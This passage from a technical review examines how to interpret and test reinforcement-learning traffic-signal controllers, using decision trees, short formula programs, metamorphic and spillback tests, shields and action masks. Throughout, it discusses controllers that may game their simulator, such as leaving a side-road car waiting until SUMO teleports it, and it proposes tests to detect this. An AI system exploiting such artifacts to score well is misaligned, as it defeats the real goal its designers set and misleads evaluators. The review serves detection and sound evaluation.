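*Co-Optimization and Interpretability of Intelligent–Traditional Signal Control Based on Spatiotemporal Pressure Perception* (2025) gives an idea of how low this can be. The researchers trained a controller in SUMO for an intersection surrounded by four max-pressure signals, with a reward that accounts for the neighbours' congestion. They recorded its decisions in ten runs and reduced the lane data to a few totals per phase, plus the difference in pressure from each neighbour. They first fitted XGBoost, which adds up the results of many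 trees and is accurate but hard to read. Then they fitted a single tree, up to six comparisons deep, to a mixture of XGBoost's probabilities and the controller's recorded actions.

This tree was 71.2% accurate, compared with about 60% for one trained without XGBoost. At one decision every 5 seconds, it would differ from the controller roughly 200 times an hour. The study claims that the tree preserves the controller's performance, but it reports no simulation in which the tree controlled the signal. Its SHAP values attribute 19.5% of the contribution to decisions to information about the neighbours, against 14.4% for a controller trained without the special reward. The difference is in the expected direction, but the values were computed on imitations of the controllers rather than on the controllers themselves.

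The study presents two paths through the tree as examples of cooperation with the neighbours, and both apply when hardly any cars are waiting at the intersection itself. On one path, a low pressure difference from the northern neighbour makes an east-west green more likely, which the study explains as relief for a congested neighbour. On the other, a low difference from the western neighbour makes a north-south green more likely, which the study explains as a response to a neighbour with little traffic. These explanations contradict each other. The study defines the difference as local pressure minus the neighbour's pressure, so a low value means a relatively busy neighbour in both cases. The second explanation is therefore wrong, which readers can tell only because the study prints the rule. The tree itself makes sense, since it holds back traffic heading for the busier side.

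A tree of this kind is also unlikely to reveal rare behaviour. Ten runs of at most 1,500 seconds contain about 3,000 decisions, and the researchers required each end point of the tree to cover at least 100 of them. Anything the controller did in fewer than 3% of its decisions therefore couldn't have its own end point.

Much higher fidelity wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose a controller exploits an artifact in 20 of 1,000 decisions. A tree that matches the controller in 95% of the other 980 decisions but misses every exploit has a fidelity of 93.1%. A tree that also copies all 20 exploits has a fidelity of 95.1%. Nobody could tell from these two figures which tree contains the exploit.

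Fidelity figures would be more informative if they were reported separately for situations in which a simulator artifact could matter, such as full exit roads, waits of several minutes, queues that reach the edge of the map and the last minute of an episode. Running the tree as the controller is also useful. If the tree has high fidelity but scores much worse than the network, the few decisions on which they differ are worth examining. If it scores about as well, those decisions contributed little to the network's score. On the Ingolstadt corridor, a handful of queue comparisons is enough to match MPLight's score, so there is no need to assume a subtle exploit to explain it.

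### What a suspect rule looks like

SUMO's rule for stuck vehicles makes it possible to predict what an exploit would look like in a tree. In the earlier example, serving a single side-road car costs the main-road drivers about 56 seconds in total, while SUMO teleports the car after 300 seconds. After 244 seconds, leaving the car where it is costs less than another 56 seconds, so keeping the main road green becomes the cheaper option. A controller that had learned this would produce a tree with a branch like the following:

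- The front car on the side road has waited 244 seconds or less: give the side road green.
- It has waited longer than 244 seconds: keep the main road green.

The second line is suspicious because a longer wait should never lower a driver's priority. The threshold alone is little evidence of a fault, since a tree that *gives* the side road green after 240 seconds has almost the same threshold but enforces a maximum wait, as a good controller should. The reader also has to check which phase the tree chooses on each side of the comparison.

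Researchers could test the suspicion by raising SUMO's limit to 600 seconds and retraining the controller. The threshold at which the exploit becomes worthwhile would move to 544 seconds, while a threshold that reflects real traffic should barely change. If they raised the limit without retraining, the controller would keep its old rule but score worse, because the abandoned cars would wait another five minutes.

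This branch would be hard to find in practice. For the first four minutes, serving the car incurs a smaller penalty, so a controller that exploits the limit would rarely leave a car waiting long enough for the second line to apply. A small tree might well omit the branch.

A tree can also exploit its simulator by leaving out a comparison. The Ingolstadt tree doesn't check whether exit roads are full, and SUMO limits any resulting gridlock by teleporting stuck cars. The tree may benefit from this even if it contains no odd thresholds. There is no evidence that it does, but counting the teleported cars during the test would settle the question.

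### Querying a record of decisions

A tree compresses a controller's behaviour and loses some of it. In *Explainability of Intelligent Transportation Systems using Knowledge Compilation*, Wollenstein-Betech, Muise and colleagues (2020) instead kept the recorded decisions and made them searchable. They trained deep Q-learning controllers in SUMO for a four-armed intersection. The controllers' only input was whether each of up to 80 stretches of road, called cells, had a car in it. After training, they ran 100 simulations per controller and turned every decision into a logical statement, such as "cell 1 is occupied, cell 2 is empty, and the controller chose the east-west phase".

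A compiler then rearranged the combined statements so that a program could quickly count the cases that match a given condition. The program estimates how likely an action is under that condition as the share of matching cases that include the action.

One query concerned a controller that observes only the cell nearest the signal for each of the eight movements. The query covered two states, both with a car waiting to go straight on from the east. The eastern left-turn cell was occupied in one state and empty in the other, and all other cells were empty in both. The result was 50% each for the east-west through and left-turn phases, so the controller presumably chose one phase when the left-turn cell was occupied and the other when it was empty. The percentages don't mean that each phase got half of the green time in such traffic.

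Another controller observed seven cells per movement. It chose a through phase in 71% of cases, and a car in the first through cell from the east raised the share of the east-west through phase from 37% to 58%. Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues considered the method successful because all the answers matched their intuition. This is a weak test, because a controller that only occasionally exploits its simulator would also seem to match intuition.

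The method counts a state that occurred once as much as one that occurred a thousand times, so it is poor for estimating green time but good for looking for rare behaviour. For example, an engineer could request every case in which the controller gave green to a phase with no cars while cars were waiting in other phases. With eight cells there are only 256 possible states, so the engineer could check them all. With 56 cells there are about 72 quadrillion, and the results cover only the states that occurred in the recorded runs.

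### Functions that only go up or down

Fidelity stops being a problem if the readable rule is itself the controller. Ault and colleagues, whose definition of a regulatable controller came up earlier, built one from a function that computes a priority for each permitted pair of movements Φ:

$$g(s,\Phi) = c_\Phi \sum_{\varphi \in \Phi} \sum_{i=1}^{6} \left(w_i\, s_i\right)^{p_i}$$

The six measurements *s* are the number of stopped cars, the number approaching, total and average stopped time, stopped cars per lane, and the average speed of approaching cars. Training sets the weights *w* and exponents *p* separately for each movement and pair. The factor *c* depends on which clearance interval the change would require, so the function can account for lost time. The pair with the highest priority gets green.

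The readable function was tested on a SUMO model of a busy intersection in Murray, Utah, with traffic counts from three days in 2019. The best method for learning during operation trained a deep Q-network alongside the function, which learned to pick the network's preferred action. This reduced delay by up to 19.4% compared with actuated control. A slower search for good parameters reduced delay by up to 30%, about as much as the Q-network alone, but took more than ten years of simulated traffic to settle. The actuated baseline allowed greens of up to 300 seconds, and therefore very long waits, which may account for part of these gains.

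In a simpler illustration with a linear function, westbound traffic keeps its green although cars have piled up in the eastbound left-turn lane. The priorities are 22.5 for westbound and 19.3 for eastbound. Of the westbound total, 11.0 comes from the speed of cars approaching in the left-turn lane, and without it the signal would switch. An engineer might accept this to avoid stopping fast cars, or object that one fast car shouldn't outweigh a queue. Ault and colleagues point out that if the eastbound lane is too short for its queue, the engineer can raise the weight of that queue.

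This design guarantees only that each measurement, taken alone, always raises a priority or always lowers it. A car that joins a queue changes several measurements at once. Suppose the priority is the number of waiting cars plus a tenth of their average wait in seconds. One car that has waited for 60 seconds gives 1 + 6 = 7. When a second car arrives, the average falls to 30 seconds and the priority to 2 + 3 = 5. The function satisfies the definition but breaks the rule that more waiting cars should never lower the priority of their own phase. The full function for the Utah intersection also has 352 parameters, which makes it hard to check by eye.

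### Short programs as controllers

*π-Light* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) searches for a much shorter rule. Its controller adds up priorities and picks a phase as max-pressure control does, but the search determines how to compute the priority of each connection from an entry lane to an exit lane. The search starts with an empty program and adds instructions such as "add the number of waiting cars" or conditions such as "if there are more than *c* cars on the exit lane". Each candidate program controls the signals for one simulated episode and scores higher if the average travel time is shorter. The search extends high-scoring programs more often and tunes the constants by trial. To keep programs readable, Gu and colleagues allow at most six elements in a sequence and two levels of conditions.

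The best program for one intersection in Hangzhou amounts to the formula

$$v = q_{in} + n_{in}^{150} - \begin{cases} n_{out} & \text{if } n_{out} > 12 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *q* is the number of waiting cars on the entry lane, *n*¹⁵⁰ is the number of all cars on that lane within 150 metres of the intersection, and *n* with the subscript "out" is the number of cars on the exit lane. A waiting car near the signal counts twice, and an approaching car counts once.

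In the earlier example, 12 cars are waiting to enter a road with a queue of 10, and 6 are waiting to enter an empty road. The formula gives the opposite answer to max-pressure control. With one lane each, the values are 12 + 12 = 24 and 6 + 6 = 12, so the first group gets green. If the exit queue grows to 13 cars, the first value drops to 24 − 13 = 11 and the second group gets green instead. This rule ignores the downstream queue up to a threshold, whereas max-pressure control always subtracts it. That is a crude version of Gregoire and colleagues' proposal to treat nearly empty roads alike.

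Gu and colleagues used CityFlow to compare programs found this way with other controllers. The table gives average travel times in seconds, and the neural column gives the time for the best neural controller they tried on each network.

| Road network | Fixed-time | Max-pressure | Best neural | π-Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou 1 | 283 | 121 | 103 | 91 |
| Hangzhou 2 | 136 | 139 | 121 | 119 |
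| Manhattan | 1,062 | 316 | 196 | 204 |
| Atlanta | 297 | 261 | 248 | 231 |
| Jinan | 457 | 340 | 295 | 275 |
| Los Angeles | 683 | 588 | 490 | 437 |

The short programs had the lowest travel time on five of the six networks. In Los Angeles they also let through 36 vehicles a minute, compared with 24 under max-pressure control, so their lower average travel time probably doesn't come from leaving trapped cars out of the count. But the search rewards low travel time across the whole network, while multi-signal neural controllers usually train on local measures such as pressure. Part of the advantage may come from this better objective rather than the form of the policy.

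The programs also worked well on road networks they weren't trained on. Those found at the second Hangzhou intersection averaged 278 seconds in Jinan, almost the same as programs found in Jinan. MPLight averaged 1,241 seconds after the same transfer. A rule with a few constants can memorise less of one place's traffic than a neural network with thousands of parameters. All these road networks were simulated in CityFlow, though, so the results provide little evidence about whether the rules depend on how CityFlow's drivers behave.

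### Can a readable rule still exploit its simulator?

The search for a program keeps any term that lowers travel time in the simulator, whether the term is sound or works only there. A reader could easily mistake the 12-car threshold in the Hangzhou formula for protection against spillback, but the program was learned at a single intersection, with no signal further along the exit roads to make cars queue.

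A steady flow of moving cars could trigger the condition anyway. If the exit lane is 300 metres long and cars drive at 40 kilometres per hour, each spends 27 seconds on it. At a saturation flow of 1,800 vehicles an hour, a car enters every 2 seconds, so about 13 are on the lane at once. The count passes 12 after roughly 25 seconds at this rate. In training, the term may therefore have worked as a timer that gave other traffic a turn. This could also be useful on a street, but it isn't spillback protection. On a 90-metre exit lane, which holds 12 cars, the condition could never apply, even when the lane was full.

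The best program for Manhattan has a more serious fault. When an entry lane has more than 10 cars, it counts only the waiting ones; otherwise it counts all cars within 200 metres. Suppose the exit lane is empty and the entry lane has 10 cars close to the signal, 2 of them waiting, so the lane's value is 10. If one more car arrives and stops, the value drops to 3. Few engineers would approve of a rule that lets an extra waiting car lower its own phase's priority, yet the program's average travel time came within 5% of the best neural controller's.

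*SymLight* (Liao, Mei and Zhang, 2025) computes the priority of a movement with a formula built from eight lane measurements and operations such as addition, multiplication and maximum, with no tunable constants. The formula therefore can't contain a threshold such as 12 cars or 244 seconds, which removes one way of fitting a simulator's quirks. The search adds one symbol at a time and again uses average travel time as its score. The paper describes the method as less rigid than earlier readable policies and reports that its formulas did better than a range of baselines on real-world traffic data.

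SymLight's notation still needs careful reading because it defines any division by zero as 1 to avoid errors. A hypothetical formula might divide the number of cars waiting to enter a road by the number waiting on it. With 6 cars waiting to enter and 1 on the road, the priority is 6. When that 1 car leaves, the priority falls to 1, although the road is now clear. Most engineers would approve of the formula at first sight because it otherwise favours movements into emptier roads.

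An engineer can find such faults in a short program with arithmetic and correct them by editing it. For example, they could replace "more than 12 cars" with "more than 30% full" and run the simulation again the same afternoon. Repeating the search under different conditions would also show what a constant represents. If researchers doubled the length of the exit lanes in a network with several signals, a threshold that guards against spillback should roughly double, because the lanes would hold twice as many cars, while a threshold that works as a timer should stay near 12.

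## How can test scenarios separate a learned principle from an exploited artifact?

The 12-car threshold in the Hangzhou formula could be a timer or a guard against spillback. Average delay on the training traffic can't show which, because the formula produces the same signals, and so the same delay, either way. Average delay also can't show whether a neural network has learned to manage queues or only to suit its simulated drivers.

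A test scenario is useful when a controller that learned the principle would act differently from one that exploits an artifact. Suppose a controller would hold traffic back in 95% of runs if it had learned the principle and in 90% if it were exploiting an artifact. Seeing it hold traffic back would then multiply the odds in favour of the principle by only about 1.06 (95/90). If the second figure were 5%, the same observation would multiply them by 19.

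### Three kinds of test

*Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language models. Its three kinds of behavioural test also suit traffic-signal controllers. The first uses simple cases with known answers. The second, a directional test, changes the input and checks that the output changes in the expected direction. The third, an invariance test, changes the input in a way that should not affect the output.

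One known-answer test puts a single car on a side street at an otherwise empty intersection, after the main road has had its minimum green. If the controller makes a decision every 10 seconds and clearance takes 5 seconds, the car should get a green within 15 seconds. A controller that has learned the usual timing of its training traffic might make the car wait much longer. It may also have had little or no training on lone cars. Kwesiga and colleagues, for example, kept demand between 50% and 105% of the intersection's capacity, because in lighter traffic the minimum greens leave little to decide.

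The right green split for steady flows is also known. In the earlier example, with flows of 900 and 300 vehicles an hour, the ratio of green times should be close to 3 to 1. The tester should accept a range around that ratio, since delay changes little near its minimum.

Most traffic situations have no such answer. Software testers call this the oracle problem, and metamorphic testing gets around it by comparing two runs of the same program. *Gimitest* (2026), a tool for testing policies trained by reinforcement learning, defines a metamorphic relation as

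$$\forall x, \forall y:\quad r_i(x,y) \implies r_o(P(x),P(y))$$

If inputs *x* and *y* are related by *r*ᵢ, the outputs of program *P* must be related by *r*ₒ. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) gives the factorial as an example. A program's result for 21! must be 21 times its result for 20!, and a tester can check this without knowing the correct value of either.

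For a signal, the second input can be the same traffic with one more standing car in lane *l*. If the exit road has room, the probability of choosing that lane's phase *a*ₗ should not fall:

$$\pi(a_l \mid s + \text{one car in lane } l) \;\ge\; \pi(a_l \mid s)$$

The readable program for Manhattan breaks this rule. A tester can generate such pairs automatically. Kwesiga and colleagues' intersection has ten approach lanes, so 1,000 recorded states would give 10,000 pairs, without anyone having to decide which phase was right in any of them. The added car should be stopped, because it can be reasonable to delay a green by a few seconds so that a car still approaching can go through with the others.

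*Gimitest* cautions that satisfying metamorphic relations is necessary but not sufficient for correctness. A controller that always keeps the main street green passes every directional test because its probabilities never change, but it never gives a green to a lone car on the side street.

In an invariance test at a symmetric intersection, the tester rotates all the traffic and the current signal by a quarter turn, and the controller's decision should rotate with them. A mirror test swaps the queues on the eastern and western arms but keeps each driver's type of turn, because a literal mirror image would put cars on the wrong side of the road and change left turns, which cross oncoming traffic, into right turns, which don't. The exit roads must also be empty or equally full, because a driver turning left from the east leaves by a different road than one turning left from the west.

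The main street in Kwesiga and colleagues' study has two through lanes in each direction and the cross street has one, so a fair test would use a half turn rather than a quarter turn. If the controller gave green to all traffic from the west before the turn, it should give green to all traffic from the east afterward.

An invariance test is good at catching a controller that has memorised which arm is usually busy, but it can't catch one that exploits teleporting, because SUMO teleports cars on every arm alike. Failing the test isn't always a fault either, since expecting more cars from the western arm may help if that arm really is busier on the street where the controller will run.

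### A spillback test, step by step

The following test checks whether a controller holds traffic back from a full road. All the numbers in the test are assumed for illustration.

Twelve cars stand in a western lane, all heading for an exit road with one lane and a length of 200 metres. At 7.5 metres per car, that road holds 26. Six cars stand in a northern lane, heading for an empty road. Everybody has waited equally long and the opposite arms are empty. A third phase has just served its last car, so serving either queue costs the same lost time. The tester switches off teleporting, holds the signal at the far end of the exit road on red and fills the road in steps. Three simple rules would choose as follows:

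| Cars on the exit road | Free spaces | Longest queue | Max-pressure | Hangzhou formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | west | west | west |
| 4 | 22 | west | west | west |
| 8 | 18 | west | north | west |
| 12 | 14 | west | north | west |
| 16 | 10 | west | north | north |
| 20 | 6 | west | north | north |
| 24 | 2 | west | north | north |
| 26 | 0 | west | north | north |

Max-pressure control switches to the northern cars when there are 7 cars on the exit road, and the Hangzhou formula switches at 13. Either could be sensible, so the test shouldn't prescribe a switching point. But at 26 cars, a green for the west is useless, because even if the far signal turned green at that moment and each driver started a second after the one in front, the last car on the exit road wouldn't move for about 25 seconds.

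The main measure is the controller's first choice of phase. The tester then lets the simulation run for a minute and counts the seconds of western green during which no car can enter the exit road. This second measure matters for controllers without detectors on the exit road, because they can't withhold the first green but could end it when the queue fails to move.

Each step uses 60 random seeds to vary the cars' exact positions and the drivers' behaviour, while the controller always takes its most probable action. The eight steps require 480 one-minute runs, or 8 hours of simulated traffic, far less than the 5,000 hours of training in Kwesiga and colleagues' study.

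To pass, a controller has to meet three conditions:

- With the exit road empty, it chooses the west in at least 54 of the 60 runs. Otherwise a controller that always neglects the west would pass by accident.
- With the exit road full, it never chooses the west. A controller that failed in 5% of such cases would have only a 0.95⁶⁰ = 4.6% chance of getting through 60 runs.
- In between, it doesn't choose the west more often as the road fills up. A rise of less than about 18 percentage points between two steps could be chance.

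Passing one version of the scenario is weak evidence that a controller has learned the principle. The Hangzhou formula and max-pressure control both passed the first version, but with 40 cars waiting in the west instead of 12, both give green to cars that can't move. The Hangzhou formula gives the west a score of 40 + 20 − 26 = 34, against 12 for the north. The tester should therefore vary the queue as well as the length of the exit road.

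A failure would show that the controller doesn't protect a full road in this situation, but not that it exploits its simulator. The exit road may be missing from its inputs, which researchers can check in the input list. Exit roads may never have filled up in training, which the training logs would show. Or the simulator may have made the consequences of gridlock too mild. To test for that, researchers can retrain several copies with teleporting off and with cars that block the intersection when their exit is full, changing nothing else. If the retrained copies pass and ordinary copies keep failing, the simulator's handling of gridlock is the likely cause.

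### Unfamiliar demand, incidents and broken detectors

Researchers have already tested learned controllers in many suitable scenarios, but they have mostly measured how much performance drops and seldom looked at which phases the controllers chose.

Kwesiga and colleagues trained one controller on demand pattern A and another on patterns A, B and C, then tested both on unfamiliar patterns D, E and F. The baseline was actuated control with timings optimised for each test pattern, and every comparison used 10 two-hour runs. They measured how much two patterns differ with an index borrowed from image comparison, in which 0 means identical patterns.

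Pattern D differs most from pattern A, by 0.603. On D, the first controller delayed eastbound traffic more than actuated control did, while the second beat actuated control on most movements. On pattern E, which differs from A by only 0.216, both controllers beat actuated control on most movements.

Kwesiga and colleagues conclude that training on varied demand makes a controller robust. That is plausible, but pattern B differs from D by only 0.349, so D was also more familiar to the second controller. They attribute the first controller's failure to a phase sequence and timing that didn't adapt to the new traffic, but they report delays, not phases. An invariance test could check this explanation. If the first controller had memorised pattern A, it should also do badly on a version of A with eastbound and westbound demand swapped, even though that version is no harder.

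Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, tested controllers under demand surges, incidents and sensor failures at one intersection in AIMSUN, a commercial simulator. The demand data came from detectors at a real intersection between 7 and 11 a.m. Their best controller received the length of the longest queue for each phase and the time since that phase's last green. In ordinary traffic, the average travel time was 202 seconds with this controller, 300 with actuated control and 341 with optimised fixed timings.

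After a simulated event, traffic from the north rose to 2.5 times its normal level for two hours. The learned controller's lead over actuated control shrank to 13 seconds, with travel times of 306 and 319 seconds. When an incident blocked lanes on one arm, travel times were 258 seconds with the learned controller and 324 with actuated control. In both cases, the learned controller had trained on the same disturbance. Controllers that had trained only on ordinary traffic did much worse, and during the incident their travel times almost tripled in extreme cases.

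To simulate sensor failures, Rodrigues and Azevedo made each detector report an empty lane about a sixth of the time. Average travel time rose from 202 to 222 seconds with dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, and to 315 seconds without it. In another test, all the data for one phase read zero for two of the four hours, and the average with dropout rose only to 234 seconds.

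The controller may have caused that 16% rise by using its timers to serve the phase it couldn't detect, as a good engineer would want, or by making a few drivers wait extremely long while everyone else drove on as before. The longest wait in each lane would distinguish the two, but Rodrigues and Azevedo report total travel time, delay and stop time instead.

Both researchers later worked on T-REX, a SUMO-based framework for testing controllers under incidents. In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025), Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues used it on five road networks with 3 to 21 signals. In each simulated hour, stationary vehicles block lanes at two random places. Drivers who learn of a blockage may take another route, and drivers approaching it slow down to about 8 kilometres per hour and change lanes early.

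The table gives average travel times in seconds, without and with incidents, for three of the networks. The greedy rule serves the phase with the most approaching vehicles. IDQN trains a separate Q-network for each signal, while FMA2C uses regional managers that set goals for the signals.

| Controller | 4×4 grid | Cologne corridor | Ingolstadt region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 205 → 214 | 76 → 117 | 295 → 309 |
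| Greedy | 145 → 161 | 135 → 158 | 302 → 334 |
| IDQN | 146 → 192 | 92 → 150 | 243 → 263 |
| FMA2C | 216 → 234 | 88 → 127 | 253 → 282 |

The figures for the two learned controllers come from their best stretch of training, so they overstate typical performance. Even so, a simple greedy rule handled incidents better than both in the grid, and fixed timings did so in the Cologne corridor. The learned controllers kept their lead in the Ingolstadt region. Much of each increase in travel time comes from the incident itself, not the controller. In the Cologne corridor, for example, travel time under fixed timings rose by 53%, although the signals ran exactly as before.

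Nguyen and colleagues also tested trained controllers with learning turned off. Controllers trained without incidents often handled incidents better than those trained with them. This seems to contradict Rodrigues and Azevedo, but their incident always blocked the same arm during the same two hours, so a controller could learn that particular incident. In T-REX the incidents occur in different places, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that controllers overfitted to the incidents in their training.

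In frozen tests by Nguyen and colleagues, FMA2C's performance fell further than IDQN's on four of the five networks, including the Ingolstadt region. These results are averaged over the four combinations of training and testing with and without incidents. Nguyen and colleagues nonetheless describe FMA2C as the more stable and adaptable design for large, irregular networks.

None of these results shows whether a controller kept giving green to a lane blocked by a stationary vehicle. Nguyen and colleagues could find out by measuring wasted green time in the same simulations.

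*Adaptive Coordination Offsets for Signalized Arterial Intersections using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) comes somewhat closer to describing behaviour. Its controller, which adjusted the offsets along a main road, had not trained on blocked lanes. The study reports that the controller still adapted to roads with low flow and high occupancy, the pattern detectors record when a lane is blocked. Delay was usually lower than under the baseline, but it varied more and was sometimes higher.

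*Traffic Signal Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning Toward Enhanced Resilience* reports that resilience improved by 23.8% to 69.2% over conventional control when severe disruptions hit the Sioux Falls test network. The signals also influenced which routes drivers took, so we can't judge from an overall resilience score how well any one intersection managed its queues.

### Proving a property for every state

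Tests cover only the states that somebody tries. Formal verification would prove a statement about every possible state, for example that a network never chooses the western phase when the exit road holds 26 cars. A program can check every state of a very small controller, such as Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues' eight-cell controller, which has 256 possible states. Verifying larger networks requires mathematical bounds on their outputs over ranges of inputs. It isn't clear that anyone has published such a proof for a trained signal controller, or has published metamorphic tests of one, though *Gimitest* describes metamorphic testing as successful for other kinds of policy.

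Researchers have done more work on correcting a controller while it runs. *Shield Synthesis* (2015) automatically builds a shield, a program between the controller and the signal that replaces forbidden outputs. One test case was a conventional controller for a crossing with a farm road. If a car left the farm road at one rare moment, the controller switched the green from one road to the other without an all-red in between, and the shield inserted one. Random testing could easily miss an error that depends on such exact timing.

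Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, extended the idea from safety to performance. Their shield tries to equalise the longest queues on the two crossing roads. Each override is penalised, so the shield intervenes only when the imbalance outweighs the penalty. In SUMO, they shielded a controller that gave each direction a fixed 20 seconds. When 65% of the traffic began to arrive on one road, the shields cut total waiting time by orders of magnitude relative to the unshielded controller. The shield updates its traffic model every 500 seconds from what it observes, but it is optimal only for that model, so it isn't guaranteed to be optimal on a real street.

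Pranger and colleagues left deep reinforcement learning controllers to future work. Good results with a shield wouldn't show that the network had learned anything, but a log of overrides would show the traffic conditions in which the shield changed the network's choice. *Using Petri Nets as an Integrated Constraint Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2024) reports a similar behavioural measure, the number of constraints each model violated. Müller and Sabatelli (2022), in *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning*, make conflicting greens impossible to select, so a test for conflicting greens would check their list of permitted phases rather than the policy.

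### What if the tester is wrong?

*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) explains that testing methods rely on an oracle, the expected output for a given input. If the tester's expectation is wrong, a good controller fails the test. Relative expectations reduce this risk. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* relates states to actions without assuming any particular action is correct, and the spillback test likewise does not specify the point at which the controller should switch.

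Testers can also run established controllers through the scenarios first. If well-tuned actuated control fails a scenario, the expectation may be mistaken, or it may be stricter than current practice. For example, actuated control would probably fail the spillback test with a full exit road because it normally has no detectors there, but few engineers would conclude that it is right to send cars into a full road.

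If it is still unclear whether the controller failed, the tester can return to the same state, force each possible action in turn, and compare everyone's delay over the next several minutes, including that of cars waiting outside the map. The action the tester expected to be wrong may cause less delay. If that is because a group of cars was about to arrive, the tester's expectation was wrong. If the advantage disappears when teleporting is turned off, the controller was exploiting the simulator.

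The test situation may also be unrealistic. Simulating a cause, such as a crash further down the exit road, is less likely to create an unrealistic queue than placing 26 cars by hand, and detector records from a real intersection can show whether such queues occur. But simulating a cause also requires assumptions. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on how drivers learn of an incident and respond to it, so they inferred or assumed those settings. T-REX also teleports any vehicle that is where a blockage should appear.

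Such assumptions affect an hour's average travel time much more than they affect a single decision. Travel time depends on how thousands of simulated drivers respond to the blockage and to each other. The controller's first choice in front of a full exit road depends only on the traffic it observes at that moment, so a tester who records that choice needs only that one traffic situation to be simulated accurately.

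## Which principles did the controller learn, and which were built into it?

A controller that doesn't send cars into a full road may not have learned to avoid doing so. Its designers may have added a hard constraint that forbids such green signals, chosen input features that favour emptier roads, or included a penalty for queues on the exit road in the reward. The controller's behaviour is evidence that it learned a principle only if the policy acquired that principle in training without the designers supplying it.

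Researchers can separate these sources by removing one at a time:

| Source | How it keeps cars out of a full road | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | A filter blocks any green into a full road | Remove the filter |
| Input features | The controller receives one number per movement, the entry queue minus the exit queue | Supply the two queues separately and retrain |
| Reward | Every car on the exit road costs the controller points | Retrain with a reward that counts only total delay |
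| Learned policy | In training, sending cars into a full road led to more delay later | The behaviour survives all of the changes above |

The line between reward and policy is not sharp, because some rewards define only good results while others prescribe behaviour. LIT's reward counted queues and included no formula for green times, so LIT learned its near-optimal timings. Alemzadeh and colleagues penalised every phase change, which built a preference for fewer changes into the reward.

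MPLight, the network that the Ingolstadt decision trees imitated, has built-in knowledge. In its original design, it receives the pressure of each movement as input, and its reward is minus the pressure of the whole intersection. In the earlier case of 12 cars facing a queue of 10 and 6 cars facing an empty road, MPLight's inputs would be 2 and 6. The network can make the right choice just by picking the larger number, because the designers' formula has already subtracted the exit queue.

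To find out what MPLight learned beyond this, researchers could run max-pressure control on the same inputs and examine the decisions that differ. Suppose the current green phase has a pressure of 5 and another phase has 6, so basic max-pressure control switches. If MPLight keeps the green because switching would waste several seconds, it has learned something about lost time, which is in neither its inputs nor its reward formula.

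### Looking behind an action mask

On phase sequencing, the most common built-in knowledge is an action mask, like the filter on the eight pairs of movements in Kwesiga and colleagues' controller. The usual method sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and rescales the rest:

$$\pi_{mask}(a \mid s) = \frac{m(a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_b m(b)\,\pi(b \mid s)}$$

Here π is the network's own probability, and *m* is 1 for an allowed action and 0 for a forbidden one.

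Suppose a green has lasted 4 seconds of its 10-second minimum. The network gives a probability of 15% to keeping it, 70% to serving the side street and 15% to the other six pairs together. The minimum-green rule allows only the first choice, so its probability becomes 100%. In the signal record, the controller respects minimum greens, although the network alone would have ended this one early 85% of the time.

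A tester can check whether the network has learned the rule that the mask enforces by logging its probabilities before masking and counting how often its preferred action was forbidden. For comparison, where the mask forbids seven of eight actions, a network with random preferences would prefer a forbidden one in 87.5% of decisions. A rate near that means the network has not learned the rule, while a rate of 5% would suggest that it has. The count should exclude decisions in which every action was allowed, since they would lower the rate.

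A high count doesn't mean that the network learned to break the rule. If the mask was also active in training, the program never carried out a forbidden action, so the network received no feedback on it. Its preference for that action carries over from similar states in which the action was allowed.

The next step is to run the controller in simulation without the minimum greens but with the clearance intervals still in place. If greens become much shorter, the mask was responsible for their length. A sharp rise in delay is harder to interpret, because the unmasked policy may create traffic conditions that it did not encounter in training. Retraining without the mask avoids this problem and shows what the controller learns from the reward and the simulator alone. It would probably not learn the long minimum greens that fast roads need, because those prevent crashes rather than delay.

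Müller and Sabatelli use masking for comfort as well as safety. Their mask permits only suitable transitions between phases, and they extended it to prevent signal behaviour that would stress road users. If drivers find such a signal predictable, that is due to the design of the mask and is little evidence of what the policy learned.

### Limits written into the choice of actions

Some designs need no mask because they never offer the controller a forbidden option. In *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity*, Zhang, Nassir and colleagues (2026) tested one such controller, MA2B-DDQN, on a Vissim model of three intersections in Melbourne. It always runs the same four phases in the same order. It sets a total duration of 30 to 70 seconds for the next two phases, and each intersection divides this time between them. Every green lasts at least 10 seconds and is followed by 3 seconds of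 amber and 2 of all-red.

Zhang and colleagues observed no extremely long or short greens and took this as a sign of stable control. But the two changes take 10 of the 70 seconds and the other phase needs at least 10, so no green can exceed 50 seconds. No phase can go without green for more than 130 seconds, either. A controller that chose its timings at random would stay within the same limits.

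These limits may also explain much of the benefit to pedestrians. In the off-peak scenario, pedestrians waited an average of 77 seconds under MA2B-DDQN and 317 seconds under fixed timings computed with Webster's formula. People who arrive at random times wait at most half a cycle on average, so an average wait of 317 seconds requires a cycle of more than 10 minutes, or more than 3.5 minutes if each person makes three crossings. MA2B-DDQN's cycle can't exceed 140 seconds. Testing the fixed-time plan with the same maximum would show how much of the improvement came from learning.

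The STDSH-MARL controller in *Spatio-temporal dual-stage hypergraph MARL for human-centric multimodal corridor traffic signal control* (Zhang, Nassir and Haghani, 2026) has more freedom. At each of six intersections on an invented corridor, also simulated in Vissim, it picks one of four phases and a green time of 8 to 45 seconds. It cannot pick the same phase twice in a row, but nothing forces it to serve every phase. So if quiet side roads get regular greens, that behavior is partly learned.

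The ban on repeats can also force needless changes. After 45 seconds of green for the main road, the signal has to change to another phase, give it at least 8 seconds and change back, even if nobody is waiting there. With 5 seconds per change, this takes at least 18 seconds. Even a policy that had learned to change only when the gain outweighs the lost time would have to do this.

### Changing only the reward

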